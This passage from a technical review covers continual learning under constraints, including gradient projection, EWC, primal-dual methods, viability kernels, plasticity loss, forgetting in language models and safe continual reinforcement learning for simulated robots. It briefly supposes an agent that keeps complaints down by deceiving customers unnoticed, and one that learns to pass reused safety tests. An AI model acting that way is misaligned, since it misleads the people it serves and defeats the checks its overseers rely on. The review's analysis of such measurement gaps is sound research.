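Averaged GEM (A-GEM), introduced by Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* (2018), replaces the separate constraints with a single one on the average old loss, which makes it much faster to compute. A-GEM would keep learning in this example. The average protected gradient is (0, 1), and the formula gives p = (1, 0), so the new task improves at a fifth of its rate under plain gradient descent. The first old task also improves, but the second gets worse by the same amount. Chaudhry and colleagues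 acknowledge that A-GEM does better on average accuracy, while GEM gives a better guarantee for the worst-off task. If the second constraint were a safety limit, averaging would let the learner violate it as long as improvements elsewhere offset the violation.

GEM worked well in its first tests. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained networks on 20 tasks in sequence, showing them each example once. Each task was to recognise handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. Average accuracy at the end was 86% with GEM and 53% with plain training. On a harder series of tasks using photographs, GEM's accuracy rose from 48.7% with 200 stored examples to 65.4% with 5,120. GEM can protect an old task only as well as the stored examples represent it.

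Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, protect the network's outputs instead of its losses. When the network already handles an example well, the gradient of the loss is close to zero and carries little information about what to protect, but the gradient of the output still shows which weight changes would alter the answer. Their method stores these output gradients and removes from each new gradient any part that lies along them. This is stricter than GEM because old outputs may not move in either direction. In the two-weight example, storing a second, independent gradient would leave no permitted step except zero, whatever the new task.

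They compared the methods on five digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels shuffled differently. The accuracies below are from the end of training.

| Method | First task | Fifth task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain training | 60.6% | 92.4% |
| EWC (a penalty on changing important weights) | 64.5% | 93.0% |
| Orthogonal projection | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| A-GEM | 85.5% | 93.9% |
| Training on all tasks together | 93.2% | 88.4% |

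Over five tasks, protecting earlier learning barely reduced new learning. But performance on the first task still fell, even under a method that in theory leaves old outputs unchanged.

One reason is that the guarantee holds only for very small steps. Suppose the old loss in the first example curves upwards equally in all directions, with a second derivative of 1. A projected step with learning rate η then raises it by ½η²(p · p) = 2.25η². With η = 0.1, the old loss rises by 0.0225 and the new loss falls by about 0.45. With η = 0.01, each step raises the old loss by a hundredth as much, but the learner needs ten times as many steps, so the total rise shrinks only to about a tenth. GEM checks whether the next step would raise the old loss, not how far the loss has already risen, so small increases can add up. Farajtabar and colleagues also found that large learning rates made their method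 worse.

Another reason is that the stored output gradients go out of date. The learner computes them once, when it finishes a task, but the true gradients change as the weights move. Abbana Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020), in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, prove that the method resists forgetting in the neural tangent kernel regime. In this idealisation, a very wide network behaves as if its output were linear in its weights, so the gradients stay constant. They also found that real networks depart from this regime in ways that matter in practice. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) identifies a further gap. The update to a layer depends on both the signals that reach it from the input and the error signals that come back from the output. Projection methods deal with the input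 signals, but the error signals can still steer updates towards directions to which old tasks are sensitive.

Orthogonal projection also needs a lot of memory. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) points out that the learner must store many gradients, each as long as the full list of weights. Farajtabar and colleagues stored 200 per task for a small network. For a network with a billion 16-bit weights, 200 gradients would take up 400 gigabytes, and the total would grow with every task. Later methods store compressed versions.

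The directions that constraints leave free in a large network may be plentiful but useless for learning. If each task used up 200 independent directions, a billion weights would last for 5 million tasks. However, *BISECT* (2026) bounds the gradient for methods that confine new learning to directions the old tasks hardly use. If the new task's features have a strength of at most ε in the r permitted directions, the gradient available for learning is at most √(rε) times the gradient at the layer's output. Natural images share many of their main features, so a new image task's features are weak in the directions the old tasks left free, and training gets almost no gradient there. *LibContinual* (2025), a survey and software library, also lists limited plasticity as a weakness of strict projection.

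### A fixed penalty

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is cheaper because it needs no old data or stored gradients while it learns the new task. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. Let v be the weights at the end of the old task. While learning the new task, the network minimises

L(w) + (s/2) Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − vᵢ)²,

where L is the new loss, s sets the strength of the penalty, and Fᵢ measures how important weight i was to the old task. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, with stiffer springs on the more important weights. Fᵢ is an entry of the Fisher information matrix. Near a good solution, it approximates how sharply the old loss curves upwards when weight i changes, and the learner can estimate it by averaging squared gradients.

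In their digit experiments, a penalty that treated all weights equally prevented much of the forgetting but also kept the network from learning the second task properly. With EWC, the network learned later tasks and retained the earlier ones. The researchers also trained agents on sets of ten Atari games, returning to each game several times. They scored each game from 0 for random play up to a cap of 1 for human level, so the maximum total was 10. Agents without EWC never got above 1 in total because they forgot each game as they learned the next. Agents with EWC learned to play several, though they had other help, including a module that identified the current game and a small number of weights reserved for each game. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the digit experiments in a paper with the same title and found that networks trained with EWC forgot much less than those trained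 without it, but learned new tasks slightly less well.

EWC protects each weight separately, so it ignores how weights act together. In the two-weight network, the old output depended only on a + b, so the two weights were equally important and EWC would penalise changes to them equally. With a suitable penalty strength, it would end up at a = 2, b = 1, the same poor compromise as the uniform penalty. The full Fisher matrix includes how weights act together, so it would penalise only changes in a + b, and training would reach a = 3, b = −1, which solves both tasks. But for a billion weights, the full matrix has 10¹⁸ entries, so EWC keeps only the diagonal.

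A fixed penalty also does not guarantee that the old loss stays low. If moving the parameters away from their old values improves the new task enough, training will move them despite the penalty. Researchers have added the same penalty to robot learners that also have safety costs, where such a change could cause a collision.

### A price that rises until the constraint holds

The designer of a fixed penalty has to guess its strength in advance. A primal-dual method adjusts the strength during training. Elenter, Javidi and colleagues (2023), in *Primal Dual Continual Learning*, give each old task a multiplier λₖ, which acts as the price of exceeding that task's limit. The learner alternates between two updates:

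- Change the weights to lower Lₜ(w) + Σ λₖ[Lₖ(w) − cₖ], with the prices held constant.
- Change each price to max(0, λₖ + η[Lₖ(w) − cₖ]).

While the loss on an old task is above its limit, the task's Lagrange multiplier keeps rising. When the loss is below the limit, the multiplier falls towards zero. The learner estimates the losses on old tasks from a small store of examples.

The final Lagrange multipliers also measure how much each constraint holds back new learning. In the two-gradient example, learning stopped where (1, −2) + 0.5(1, 1) + 1.5(−1, 1) = (0, 0), so the multipliers are 0.5 for the first old task and 1.5 for the second. Letting the second old task's loss rise by 0.01 would allow the new task's loss to fall by about 0.015, while the same rise on the first would allow a fall of only about 0.005. Elenter and colleagues prove an approximate version of this relationship for networks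 that are flexible enough and have enough stored data. They use the multipliers to give more memory to the tasks that constrain learning most.

Elenter and colleagues also show how loose the limits can be set to guarantee that a solution exists. If the sets of optimal weights for any two tasks are within a distance δ of each other, and the loss changes by at most M per unit of distance, it is enough to let each old loss exceed its minimum by Mδ. This guarantee therefore requires the designer to tolerate more forgetting when the tasks differ more. When Elenter and colleagues set a limit too tight, the network kept violating it, and the limit's dual variable could grow without bound. The designer can at least see this growth, whereas the Ideal Continual Learner would stay with the old task and give no such warning.

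In experiments on images, speech and medical scans, the method usually combined high accuracy with little forgetting. It did less well on speech when it had few stored examples, and in some settings no method clearly beat ordinary replay.

*Theoretical Foundations of Continual Learning via Drift-Plus-Penalty* (2026) similarly keeps a running total of past violations, and gives the constraint more weight as the total grows. Its bounds on forgetting depend on how much the tasks vary. The constraint applies over the long term, so the learner can exceed a limit for a while and make up for it later. That seems reasonable when the learner partly forgets a skill, but not when it breaks a rule against deleting a customer's files.

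In *SAMBAR*, Shrivastava, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a rising penalty on robots without storing old demonstrations. They trained π0.5, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements, on 32 simulated tasks. Then they taught it three more in sequence: putting a pot on a stove, a bowl in a drawer and a bottle on a rack. Their method, SAMBAR, penalizes moving each weight away from its old value, and the penalty rises fastest for weights that mattered more to the old tasks than to the new one. The table gives success rates after the last task.

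| Method | 32 earlier tasks | Pot | Bowl | Bottle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain training | 12.9% | 0% | 60% | 84% |
| Fixed penalty, all weights equal | 58.3% | 0% | 42% | 80% |
| Fixed penalty, weighted by importance (EWC) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Rising price, all weights equal | 89.8% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Rising price, weighted by importance (SAMBAR) | 88.2% | 84% | 70% | 82% |
| Replay of old demonstrations | 95.4% | 100% | 98% | 88% |

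The rising penalty prevented forgetting and the importance weights allowed new learning, but neither was enough alone. Replay beat SAMBAR on every measure, so SAMBAR is mainly useful when the old demonstrations are unavailable. It also needs a record of how important each weight was in the original training, which the model's developer would have to release.

The comparison with EWC is of limited use because Shrivastava and colleagues gave every penalty method the same strength, 0.02, to isolate the effect of each component. EWC forgot more than plain training did, which suggests that its penalty was too weak to prevent much forgetting. On a real robot arm, with four earlier tasks and two new ones, both EWC and SAMBAR retained all four earlier tasks. SAMBAR succeeded in four out of five attempts at each new task, while EWC succeeded in four out of five at the first and two out of five at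 the second.

SAMBAR's formulas also imply, though the paper doesn't discuss it, that the network would unlearn the new task if training went on until every constraint held exactly. The constraint compares each weight with an average of its current and old values. If a weight is nine times as important to the old tasks as to the new one, the measured violation is 90% of the distance it has moved, and if the ratio is reversed, 10%. Either way, the violation is zero only when the weight is back at its old value. SAMBAR works because training stops before then, after 20,000 steps per task in this experiment, when the weights important to the old tasks have moved back and the others haven't yet. This makes it closer to a compromise that depends on when training stops than to learning under a hard constraint.

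### Staying where safety can be maintained

All of these methods constrain how learning changes the network. A robot's designer may care more about where the robot goes. Avoiding failure one step ahead isn't enough, because some states that aren't failures still lead inevitably to one. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) defines the viability kernel as the set of all states from which the agent can avoid failure forever.

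A cart rolls towards a wall. At each step it can slow down by at most one square per step, and then it moves. If it starts at speed 3 with three free squares ahead, it can brake to 2, then 1, then 0, and stop just before the wall. If it has only two free squares, braking to 2 uses them both up, and on the next step it must move at least one more square, so it crashes. The second cart had not hit anything at the start, but it was already outside the viability kernel because no amount of braking allowed could prevent the crash.

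Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compute the viability kernel by repeated elimination. They start with all states that are not failures, and in each round they remove every state from which no action is certain to keep the agent in the set. After k rounds, the remaining states are those from which the agent can stay safe for at least k more steps. The second round removes the doomed cart. Wang and Zhang prove that, under standard mathematical conditions, the sets shrink to exactly the kernel.

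A safety filter can then block any action that would take the agent out of the kernel and substitute one that keeps it in. The filter doesn't restrict the network's weights, and it will block the same actions however much the network changes, even if it forgets everything. New skills also don't add constraints, so the kernel doesn't shrink as the agent learns. The agent can learn a skill only if the skill is possible inside the kernel.

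But someone has to know the kernel, or the agent has to estimate it. Wang and Zhang estimate it from recorded data and prove that the estimate contains only safe states if the environment is deterministic and the estimation errors are small enough. They note that the procedure may still remove a wrongly kept state in a later round, but it never restores a wrongly removed one, and it may then remove other states that relied on it. An agent could therefore be barred from safe states.

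An agent that learns by trial and error usually has a weaker guarantee. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines viability as staying safe for a limited number of steps with high probability. The remaining risk accumulates over a lifetime. If an agent has a 99.9% chance of staying safe through each 1,000 steps, and the periods are independent, its chance of staying safe for a million steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

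### Constraints that the learner can only sample

Whichever method enforces a constraint, the learner has to measure the constraint on a finite set of examples, which introduces error. Peng and colleagues bound this error. With n weights and m examples of a task, the bound shrinks roughly as √(n log m/m), so it is useful only when there are many more examples than weights. Many modern networks have more weights than examples, and for them the bound guarantees very little. The bound also grows slowly with the number of tasks, and for an infinite sequence of tasks it would require infinitely many examples of each one.

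Testing a safety limit directly takes much less work, but it has the same problem with endless learning. Suppose the limit is one unsafe act per 1,000 cases. An agent exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 independent test cases without an unsafe act, so a clean result is fairly good evidence that an agent is below the limit. But an agent that makes 1,000 updates takes the test 1,000 times. To keep the total chance of wrongly passing at 5%, each test needs about 9,900 cases for 1,000 updates and about 16,800 for a million, and the tests would have to keep growing for an agent that never stops updating. The cases should also be new each time, because otherwise the agent may learn to pass those particular cases.

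More cases don't help if the test measures the wrong thing. In the first gradient example, the learner protected the direction (1, 1). Suppose the loss the designer cares about has gradient (1, 2). The projected step (1.5, −1.5) passes the learner's check exactly, but that loss still rises at a rate of 1.5, half as fast as without protection. Similarly, if a designer wants an agent not to deceive customers but counts only complaints, every method in this section will hold complaints down, even if the agent does this by deceiving customers without their noticing.

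## Experiments on forgetting and on losing the ability to learn

Controlled training runs can separate forgetting from loss of plasticity, because the researcher chooses the tasks, their order and what to test afterwards. Most early experiments used small networks that recognise images. Since 2025, many have used language models.

### Networks that gradually stop learning

Dohare and colleagues built their tasks from 1,000 kinds of photograph, which can form about half a million pairs. For each pair, the network went through 1,200 training images 250 times, and the researchers then tested it on 200 new ones. In an earlier version of the paper, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. Accuracy declined at every training step size the researchers tried.

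In a second experiment, a network learned to recognise 5 kinds of object, then 10, and so on up to 100. It kept training on the old kinds too, so forgetting couldn't explain a decline. At each stage, the researchers compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same images. Earlier training helped at first, but after 40 kinds it lowered accuracy. At 100 kinds, the old network's accuracy was 5% lower than that of the one trained from scratch.

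A network can also lose plasticity when the task never changes. In one experiment, a simulated ant-like robot learned to walk using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. On a floor with constant friction, the robot improved for about 3 million steps and then got worse, and after 20 million steps it failed in every attempt. The data a robot learns from changes as its behaviour changes, even if the world stays the same.

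Each unit in a network adds up its weighted inputs and passes on a result. Over time, many units went dormant, others became near copies of each other, and the weights in the ant's network kept growing. Some popular training techniques made the loss of plasticity worse. Pulling all weights slightly towards zero at each step often reduced it. Very wide networks lost less plasticity than narrow ones, but still lost some.

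In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Juliani and Ash later examined the problem more extensively in the kind of reinforcement learning used to train the ant. The cause is still unsettled. The explanations cited in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) include dormant units and the curvature of the loss.

### Resetting the least-used units

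Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, adds one operation to ordinary training. Each unit has a usefulness score, which is a running average of the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. Occasionally, the algorithm picks the unit with the lowest score in a layer, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. The unit then has no effect on the output until training changes its outgoing weights. The algorithm does not reset it again for a fixed number of updates, 100 in the photograph experiment. In the object experiment, a layer of 512 units had only about one reset every 200 updates.

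Continual backpropagation did better than every other method over the 5,000 photograph-pair tasks. It completely removed the handicap in the object experiment. Combined with a slight pull on the weights towards zero, it also let the ant keep improving for all 50 million steps.

But this method only protects the ability to learn, and the network can still lose what it has already learned. The running average keeps 99% of its old value at each update. If a unit serves only one skill and is inactive for 1,000 updates, its score falls to about 0.004% of its earlier value, and the unit becomes a likely candidate for a reset. This follows from the formula. The photograph experiment couldn't have shown it because the researchers never returned to earlier pairs. A lifelong agent would need something else to protect skills it seldom uses.

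### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Developers usually teach a trained language model new skills in one of two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model to produce good answers written by people or other models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a checker scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Training on answers the current model has just produced is called on-policy.

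Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning by teaching a language model with 3 billion weights mathematics, chemistry or the use of software tools, and by teaching a robot model to pick up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting that each method reached. With reinforcement learning, scores on unrelated tests hardly changed as the new skill improved. With supervised fine-tuning, models reached similar skill only by losing older abilities, most sharply in mathematics.

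Their explanation is that reinforcement learning changes the model's outputs less. They measured the change by the KL divergence, which for a single question is

KL = Σ p(y) ln[p(y)/q(y)],

where p(y) is the old model's probability of giving answer y and q(y) is the new model's.

Suppose the old model gives answer A 60% of the time, B 20% and C 20%, and that A and B are both correct. Reinforcement learning makes both correct answers more likely in proportion, and might end at 74.25%, 24.75% and 1%. If the demonstrations all use B, supervised fine-tuning might end at 1%, 98% and 1%, so the model almost never gives A, even though A is correct. Both models are right 99% of the time, but the KL divergence is 0.43 nats for the first and 2.74 for the second.

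Shenfeld and colleagues tested this explanation on a small network that already recognised clothes and was trained to label handwritten digits as even or odd. The network could answer with any digit of the right parity, so there were many equally correct ways to answer. The KL divergence on the digits accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothes, while measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58%. In the language models, the KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

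They then worked out which set of correct digit labels would change the network's outputs the least, and used those labels for supervised fine-tuning. That network forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that the choice of training answers matters more than the training algorithm. Learning from wrong answers does not seem to explain why reinforcement learning forgets less. A version that learned only from the model's own correct answers retained old skills about as well, and a supervised method that added wrong answers did not.

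This training doesn't check old skills, so it tends to preserve them but isn't constrained to. Shenfeld and colleagues measured the change in outputs only on the new task, and they don't know why a large change there would damage old skills.

### When reinforcement learning still forgets

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) suspected in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that earlier tests had been too easy, because models may have seen the material in their original training. They collected five recent tasks that combine images and text, such as navigation and reading financial charts, and trained a model with 4 billion weights on them in sequence. The table gives average accuracy over the five tasks. GRPO and GSPO are common reinforcement learning methods, and CPO is the researchers' own.

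| Method | Just after learning each task | After the last task | Drop, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% | 22.5 |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 10.9 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% | 6.5 |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 14.1 |
| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% | 2.4 |

Models trained with reinforcement learning forgot less than those trained with supervised fine-tuning, but they still lost 11 to 14 points over only five tasks. A KL penalty, which discourages the model from changing its outputs, helped somewhat here. Across three model sizes, though, it consistently reduced learning without consistently improving final accuracy. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the penalty measuring changes in the model's outputs on questions from the current task, while forgetting depends on changes on questions from old tasks.

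They prove that if scores range from 0 to 1, the drop on an old task is at most √(HD/2), where H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens (words or parts of words) and D is the average KL divergence per token on that task's questions. A designer could in principle enforce a limit on D, but the limit would have to be extremely strict, at most 0.0000002 nats to guarantee a loss of no more than one percentage point with answers of up to 1,000 tokens.

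After each task, CPO finds the weights that moved the most and penalises any later movement of them. This doesn't enforce the bound. It is a soft constraint on weights, like EWC, but it takes less computation than EWC's importance estimates. CPO learned new tasks almost as well as GSPO, with accuracy just after each task 0.3 points lower. Penalising an equally large random set of weights barely reduced forgetting.

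After training with CPO, the model's average score on eleven outside benchmarks rose from 59.5% to 64.3%, but its score on RealWorldQA, a test about everyday scenes, fell from 68.2% to 49.4%. A designer who had set a minimum score on each benchmark would have rejected this model.

The KL explanation has also had mixed results. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that a larger KL divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset, but often with less on another. Each comparison used only six trained models, so this is weak evidence against the explanation. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) uses a simple mathematical model to offer a complementary explanation, in which demonstrations teach a style as well as a correct answer, and fitting the style can change decisions that were previously correct.

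### Forgetting when the tasks stay the same

Something similar to the ant's collapse happens in language models. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems in random order, and the models still lost the ability to solve some of them.

For each problem, the researchers recorded the best success rate the model had reached so far. The attained gain is the average rise from the starting rate to the best rate, and the unrecovered loss is the average fall from the best rate to the current one. Developers normally see only the difference between the two, which is the change in the average score, so the loss is hidden. One model with 8 billion weights attained a gain of 28.2 points in mathematics but then lost 17.5 of them, so its score rose by only 10.7.

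The loss comes partly from how the method scores answers. The model answers each problem several times, and training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, none beats the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. It therefore stops learning from problems it has mastered, and if it later forgets one completely, it can't relearn it because it never produces a correct answer to reinforce.

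To isolate this effect, the researchers saved successful answers from a reinforcement learning run and used them for supervised training. Some models saw the answers in their original order, and others saw them shuffled. The original order caused more unrecovered loss than the shuffled order in all six comparisons. For one model learning to code, the loss was 12.4 points with the original order and 4.3 with the shuffled order.

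A real learner can replay old answers, although it can't shuffle in ones it hasn't produced yet. Mixing saved successes into reinforcement learning cut the 8-billion-weight model's unrecovered loss to 4.5 points. Its attained gain, one measure of learning, also fell, to 22.1, but its final score was 41.3% with replay and 34.4% without it. Across eight comparisons, replay reduced the attained gain in six and raised the final score in seven.

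On puzzles where letters stand for digits, standard training largely stopped improving within 150 steps because the model no longer solved enough problems to learn from. It finished at 31.8%, compared with 58.6% with replay. In this case, protecting the model against forgetting also protected its ability to learn. The stall looks like loss of plasticity, but it can happen without units going dormant, so resetting units might not fix it.

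Replay is a soft constraint because training gives old successes only some weight. Shen and colleagues found that it gave a better trade-off than a KL penalty, which resists useful changes along with harmful ones.

### Changing only a few memory slots

Another way to reduce forgetting is to let training change only a small part of the model. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) used a 1.3-billion-weight language model in which one layer was a memory with a million slots. Each slot holds a list of trained numbers. For every token, the model reads only the few slots that best match it.

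Training every slot that the model reads still causes severe forgetting, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. Lin and colleagues therefore counted how often the model read each slot while processing 1,000 batches of ordinary text. When a new fact arrives, each slot receives the score

share of the reads for this fact × ln[1001/(n + 1)],

where n is the number of ordinary batches that used the slot. A slot that all 1,000 batches used scores zero, however often the new fact calls on it. For a slot that none of them used, the logarithm is 6.9. Training changes the 500 slots with the highest scores, or 0.05% of the memory, and freezes everything else.

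The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, then tested it on other questions. Its score on those questions fell by 11% with the sparse method, by 89% when training could change all the weights, and by 71% with LoRA, a popular method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. The sparse method learned at least as many of the new facts, so slower learning does not explain why it forgot less in this test. Raising the learning rate still increased both learning and forgetting.

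Freezing strictly constrains the weights but guarantees little about behaviour, because any old answer that relies on one of the 500 unfrozen slots can change. Each fact unfreezes its own set of slots, so 1,000 facts could alter half the memory if the sets never overlapped. The slot selection protects whatever knowledge the sample of ordinary text represents. When the researchers based the counts on the trivia questions instead, the model forgot significantly more.

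The test covered only facts, which a system can also look up in a database, and Lin and colleagues list skills such as coding as future work. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added memory layers to models that were already trained. It again found less forgetting than with full fine-tuning, though the trade-off between retention and learning varied by task.

### A model that teaches itself

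Self-distillation takes the opposite approach and allows every weight to change. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, wanted the benefits of on-policy training for tasks that have demonstrations but no automatic way to score answers. They use one model in two roles:

1. The student sees only the question and writes an answer.
2. The teacher, which is the same model or a slowly updated copy of it, sees the question and an expert's demonstration.
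3. At each token of the student's answer, training moves the student's probabilities for the next token towards the teacher's.

The teacher is good at the task because it has seen the demonstration, but its outputs remain similar to the original model's. On software tool use, the original model solved 42% of the problems and the teacher solved all of them. The teacher's outputs differed from the original model's by 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 nats for a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations.

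With self-distillation, one model learned chemistry, tool use and medical question answering in sequence without losing earlier skills. Under supervised fine-tuning, each skill declined once training moved on to the next. The model also learned facts more thoroughly with self-distillation. After training on articles about natural disasters in 2025, it correctly answered 98% of indirect questions, such as which countries had needed aid, compared with 80% after supervised fine-tuning.

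Self-distillation needs about 2.5 times the computation of supervised fine-tuning and four times the training time. Its results also depend on how well the model learns from an example in its prompt. A model with 3 billion weights did worse with self-distillation than with supervised fine-tuning, while one with 14 billion did seven points better. Staying close to the old behaviour also limits what the method can teach. Shenfeld and colleagues had difficulty using it to turn a model that answers directly into one that reasons step by step. Some forgetting remained, and the method doesn't include a check for it.

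On-policy answers may not be what reduces the forgetting. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) compared students trained on their own answers with students trained on answers from elsewhere, using the same settings. The students trained on their own answers forgot slightly more in nearly every comparison. The learning rate had a much larger effect, and with one version of the training objective, lowering it removed most of the forgetting with little loss of accuracy on the new task. These experiments concern distillation, so they don't overturn the results on reinforcement learning, but they show that a comparison at a single learning rate can be misleading.

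### Parts that learn at different speeds

*Nested Learning* (2025) proposes models whose parts update at different rates. When an ordinary language model is in use, its context changes constantly while its weights never change. The paper's design, Hope, adds a chain of blocks that update at rates between these extremes. Each block holds its weights constant while the model reads a stretch of text, then updates them once at the end. The stretches are short for fast blocks and long for slow ones, so new information changes the fast blocks first and can gradually influence the slower ones.

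*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a forum post, summarises the experiments. In one, models had to learn to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other from material in their context. An ordinary model largely lost the first language when it learned the second. A model with three levels of blocks did nearly as well as if it had learned only one language.

In exchange, the system must compute weight updates while in use, and each user may need a separate copy of the changed weights. The largest model trained from scratch with the full design had 1.3 billion weights, far fewer than current commercial models have. Slow blocks change less often, but the design doesn't specify any abilities they must keep. *Nested Learning* treats forgetting as a natural result of compressing experience into limited capacity, which agrees with the theory that an agent smaller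 than its world must forget.

### Measuring learning separately from ability

A strong model may do well on a series of tasks without learning anything from them, so a high score is poor evidence of continual learning. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) therefore runs each agent twice on five streams of 100 subtasks, once carrying forward the reusable skills it saves along the way and once facing each subtask independently. It measures learning as the difference between the two scores. By this measure, an agent that improves from 50% to 60% has learned more than one that improves from 80% to 81%, although the second is more useful and had less room to improve.

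*Continual Learning Bench* (2026) relies on hidden structure that an agent can discover only by working through many related cases. Its six domains include software engineering, database analysis and forecasting, and the rewards range from accuracy to profit. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) describes several of the streams in detail:

- 40 questions about a database, whose layout changes after the first 20
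- 120 hands of poker against opponents that change four times
- 90 radio scans, in three stages with different arrangements of channels
- 12 sales forecasts in chronological order.

The database stream tests whether an agent can discard knowledge as well as keep it. An agent that had to preserve every answer from the first half would do badly in the second half.

According to *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), AgentCL (Shu and colleagues, 2026) uses controlled streams of coding, research and language reasoning tasks to test an agent's memory and its ability to combine what it learned in separate tasks. The assignments in *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) are closer to office work. They are drawn from 89 professional roles and arranged in 120 ladders of five, in which later assignments require what the agent could learn from earlier ones.

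These benchmarks measure whether experience helps, but their streams are short for a test of lifelong learning. Dohare and colleagues note that loss of plasticity may not occur over a small number of tasks, and their photograph experiment ran for thousands of tasks. The language-model experiments on forgetting are even shorter: the self-distillation sequence has three tasks, and Luo and colleagues' has five. A method could pass all of these tests and still stop learning after a year of continuous use.

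## Experiments with simulated robots that must stay within safety limits

In the experiments so far, the networks had to retain skills but had no limits on their behaviour. A robot that works for years has to adapt when a part breaks, remember how it used to move in case someone repairs the part, and stay within its safety limits throughout. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, tested eight learning methods on simulated robots that faced all three demands at once.

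### Keeping old skills and safety limits together

In each task, the robot earns a reward for progress and incurs a cost for unsafe acts. Write Rₖ(π) for the expected total reward of policy π on task k, and Cₖ(π) for its expected total cost. When task t arrives, the learner has to maximise Rₜ(π), subject to two sets of constraints:

- Old skills: Rₖ(π) ≥ Rₖ* − ε for every earlier task k.
- Safety: Cₖ(π) ≤ dₖ for every task k so far, including the present one.

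Here Rₖ* is the reward of the best policy the learner found while training on task k, ε is how much of that reward the designer is willing to lose, and dₖ is the safety limit for that task. Suppose a robot learned to earn a reward of 100 per run on carpet, ε is 10, and the limit is 25 unsafe steps per run. After the robot learns to walk on ice, it must still earn at least 90 per run on carpet and average at most 25 unsafe steps per run on each surface.

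The safety constraints are soft because they limit the average number of unsafe steps per run, so a robot with none in one run and 50 in the next still meets the limit of 25.

### Broken legs and a mug of coffee

One of the robots was a simulated cheetah with a front leg and a back leg. Its reward was its forward speed minus a small penalty for effort, and it incurred a cost of 1 for every time step spent above the speed limit of 3.21 metres per second. Every million steps, the researchers removed a leg or put it back. The cheetah started intact and was intact for four of the eight periods. It spent two periods without its back leg and two without its front leg. The speed limit never changed, but the cheetah had to find a new way to move each time. A four-legged ant followed the same schedule with a limit of 2.62 metres per second, but it lost both front legs or both back legs at once.

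The third robot was an arm that had to turn off a tap, push a button and close a drawer, then repeat all three, with two million steps for each task. A coffee mug stood between the arm and its goal. The cost at each step was the mug's tilt in degrees, so a mug lying on its side added 90 per step. The researchers had first tried a standard sequence of ten tasks, but their methods couldn't reliably learn most of them even without the mug.

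### The eight methods

Coursey and colleagues compared these methods:

- **PPO**, which ignores costs and old tasks.
- **CPO** (constrained policy optimisation), which looks at each update for the policy with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted cost is within the limit and whose outputs stay close to the present policy's.
- **PPO-Lag**, which puts a price on cost and raises it while the cost is above the limit.
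- **CPPO-PID**, which also adjusts the price according to how fast the cost is rising and how long it has been too high.
- **PPO+EWC**, which penalises changes to weights that were important for old tasks.
- **Experience replay**, which draws half of each update's data from a store of past experience.
- **Safe EWC**, the researchers' own method, which is PPO+EWC with five times the cost subtracted from the reward.
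- **Cost-Fisher EWC**, also their own, which is PPO+EWC with less protection for weights associated with unsafe behaviour.

None of these methods enforces everything the definition requires. CPO, PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID check costs only on the current task, and EWC protects weights, not rewards or costs. The experiment therefore compares methods that only roughly approximate learning under both sets of constraints.

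### Lower cost, and what it came from

The table gives averages over all tasks and five random seeds, which are repeat runs with different random choices. Forgetting is the drop in reward between the end of one visit to a task and the start of the next visit to it, as a share of the reward the robot had gained by learning. Experience replay ran out of memory on the ant and the arm.

| Method | Cheetah: reward | Cheetah: forgetting | Cheetah: cost | Arm: success | Arm: cost |
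| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 | 89% | 112,210 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 | 85% | 68,818 |
| PPO-Lag | 1,554 | 0.284 | 831 | 12% | 55,758 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.242 | 577 | 1% | 18,057 |
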